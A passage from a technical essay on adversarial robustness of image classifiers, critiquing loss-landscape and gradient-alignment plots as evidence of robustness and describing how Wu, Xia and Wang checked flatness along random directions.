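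That comparison mixes two budgets. The published loss curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the two networks' robust accuracies were only 2.3 points apart, so one would expect the curves to be similar. The result still illustrates why a plot's range matters, because a plot that stops at 0.1 can't show that one of the networks will fail almost completely at 0.2.

In the summary, Durgule also describes the networks' gradient alignment as similar, but the first-step cosines were far apart, at 0.758 and 0.198. The network with the less consistent gradients was more robust at the larger budget, so consistent gradients are not a reliable sign of robustness either.

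He found that the networks differed most clearly in the step at which each attack first succeeded. The ordinary network usually failed after the first step. The network trained at 0.1 failed at many different steps, while many images survived the whole attack on the network trained at 0.2. But the accuracy table implies that about 85% of correctly classified images survive at this budget on the network trained at 0.1, and about 89% on the one trained at 0.2. Most images therefore had no failure step on either network, and the difference between the two can't be as large as their accuracies at 0.2 might suggest.

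The number of steps to failure is more relevant to robustness than the loss, because it depends on when the prediction changes. However, it doesn't measure the straight-line distance from the input to the decision boundary, since each attack began at a random point and followed a bent path. The study also covers only one small network design and one dataset.

### Repeating the plot

A researcher who draws conclusions from flatness should at least show that it doesn't depend on the direction chosen. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* includes such a check for slices through the weights. Wu, Xia and Wang plotted the curve for each saved version of a network along ten random directions and found that the ten curves had very similar shapes.

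They also compared the curves with two-dimensional surfaces at three stages of training. They plotted the change in loss from the centre, because the loss at the centre differed between stages. Both showed a flatter loss at epoch 100 than at epoch 200. A surface took about four days to compute on a single graphics card and a curve took about two hours, so they used curves for the rest of the study.

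Wu, Xia and Wang also tested the link between flatness and the gap they wanted to predict between robust accuracy on training and test images. The link appeared with other network designs, datasets and learning-rate schedules. Neither *DRIFT* nor *AdaGAT* includes a comparable test for its loss surfaces.

Repeating the plot along ten random directions in input space would not be enough. If the two-variable margin above were extended to thousands of variables, all ten curves would probably be flat, and their agreement would make the wrong conclusion look more reliable. The repeats should also include directions from several attacks and random starts, cover many images, and extend to the edge of the perturbation budget. Reporting the largest rise in loss across all the plots, alongside the average, would reveal a harmful direction that the average could hide.
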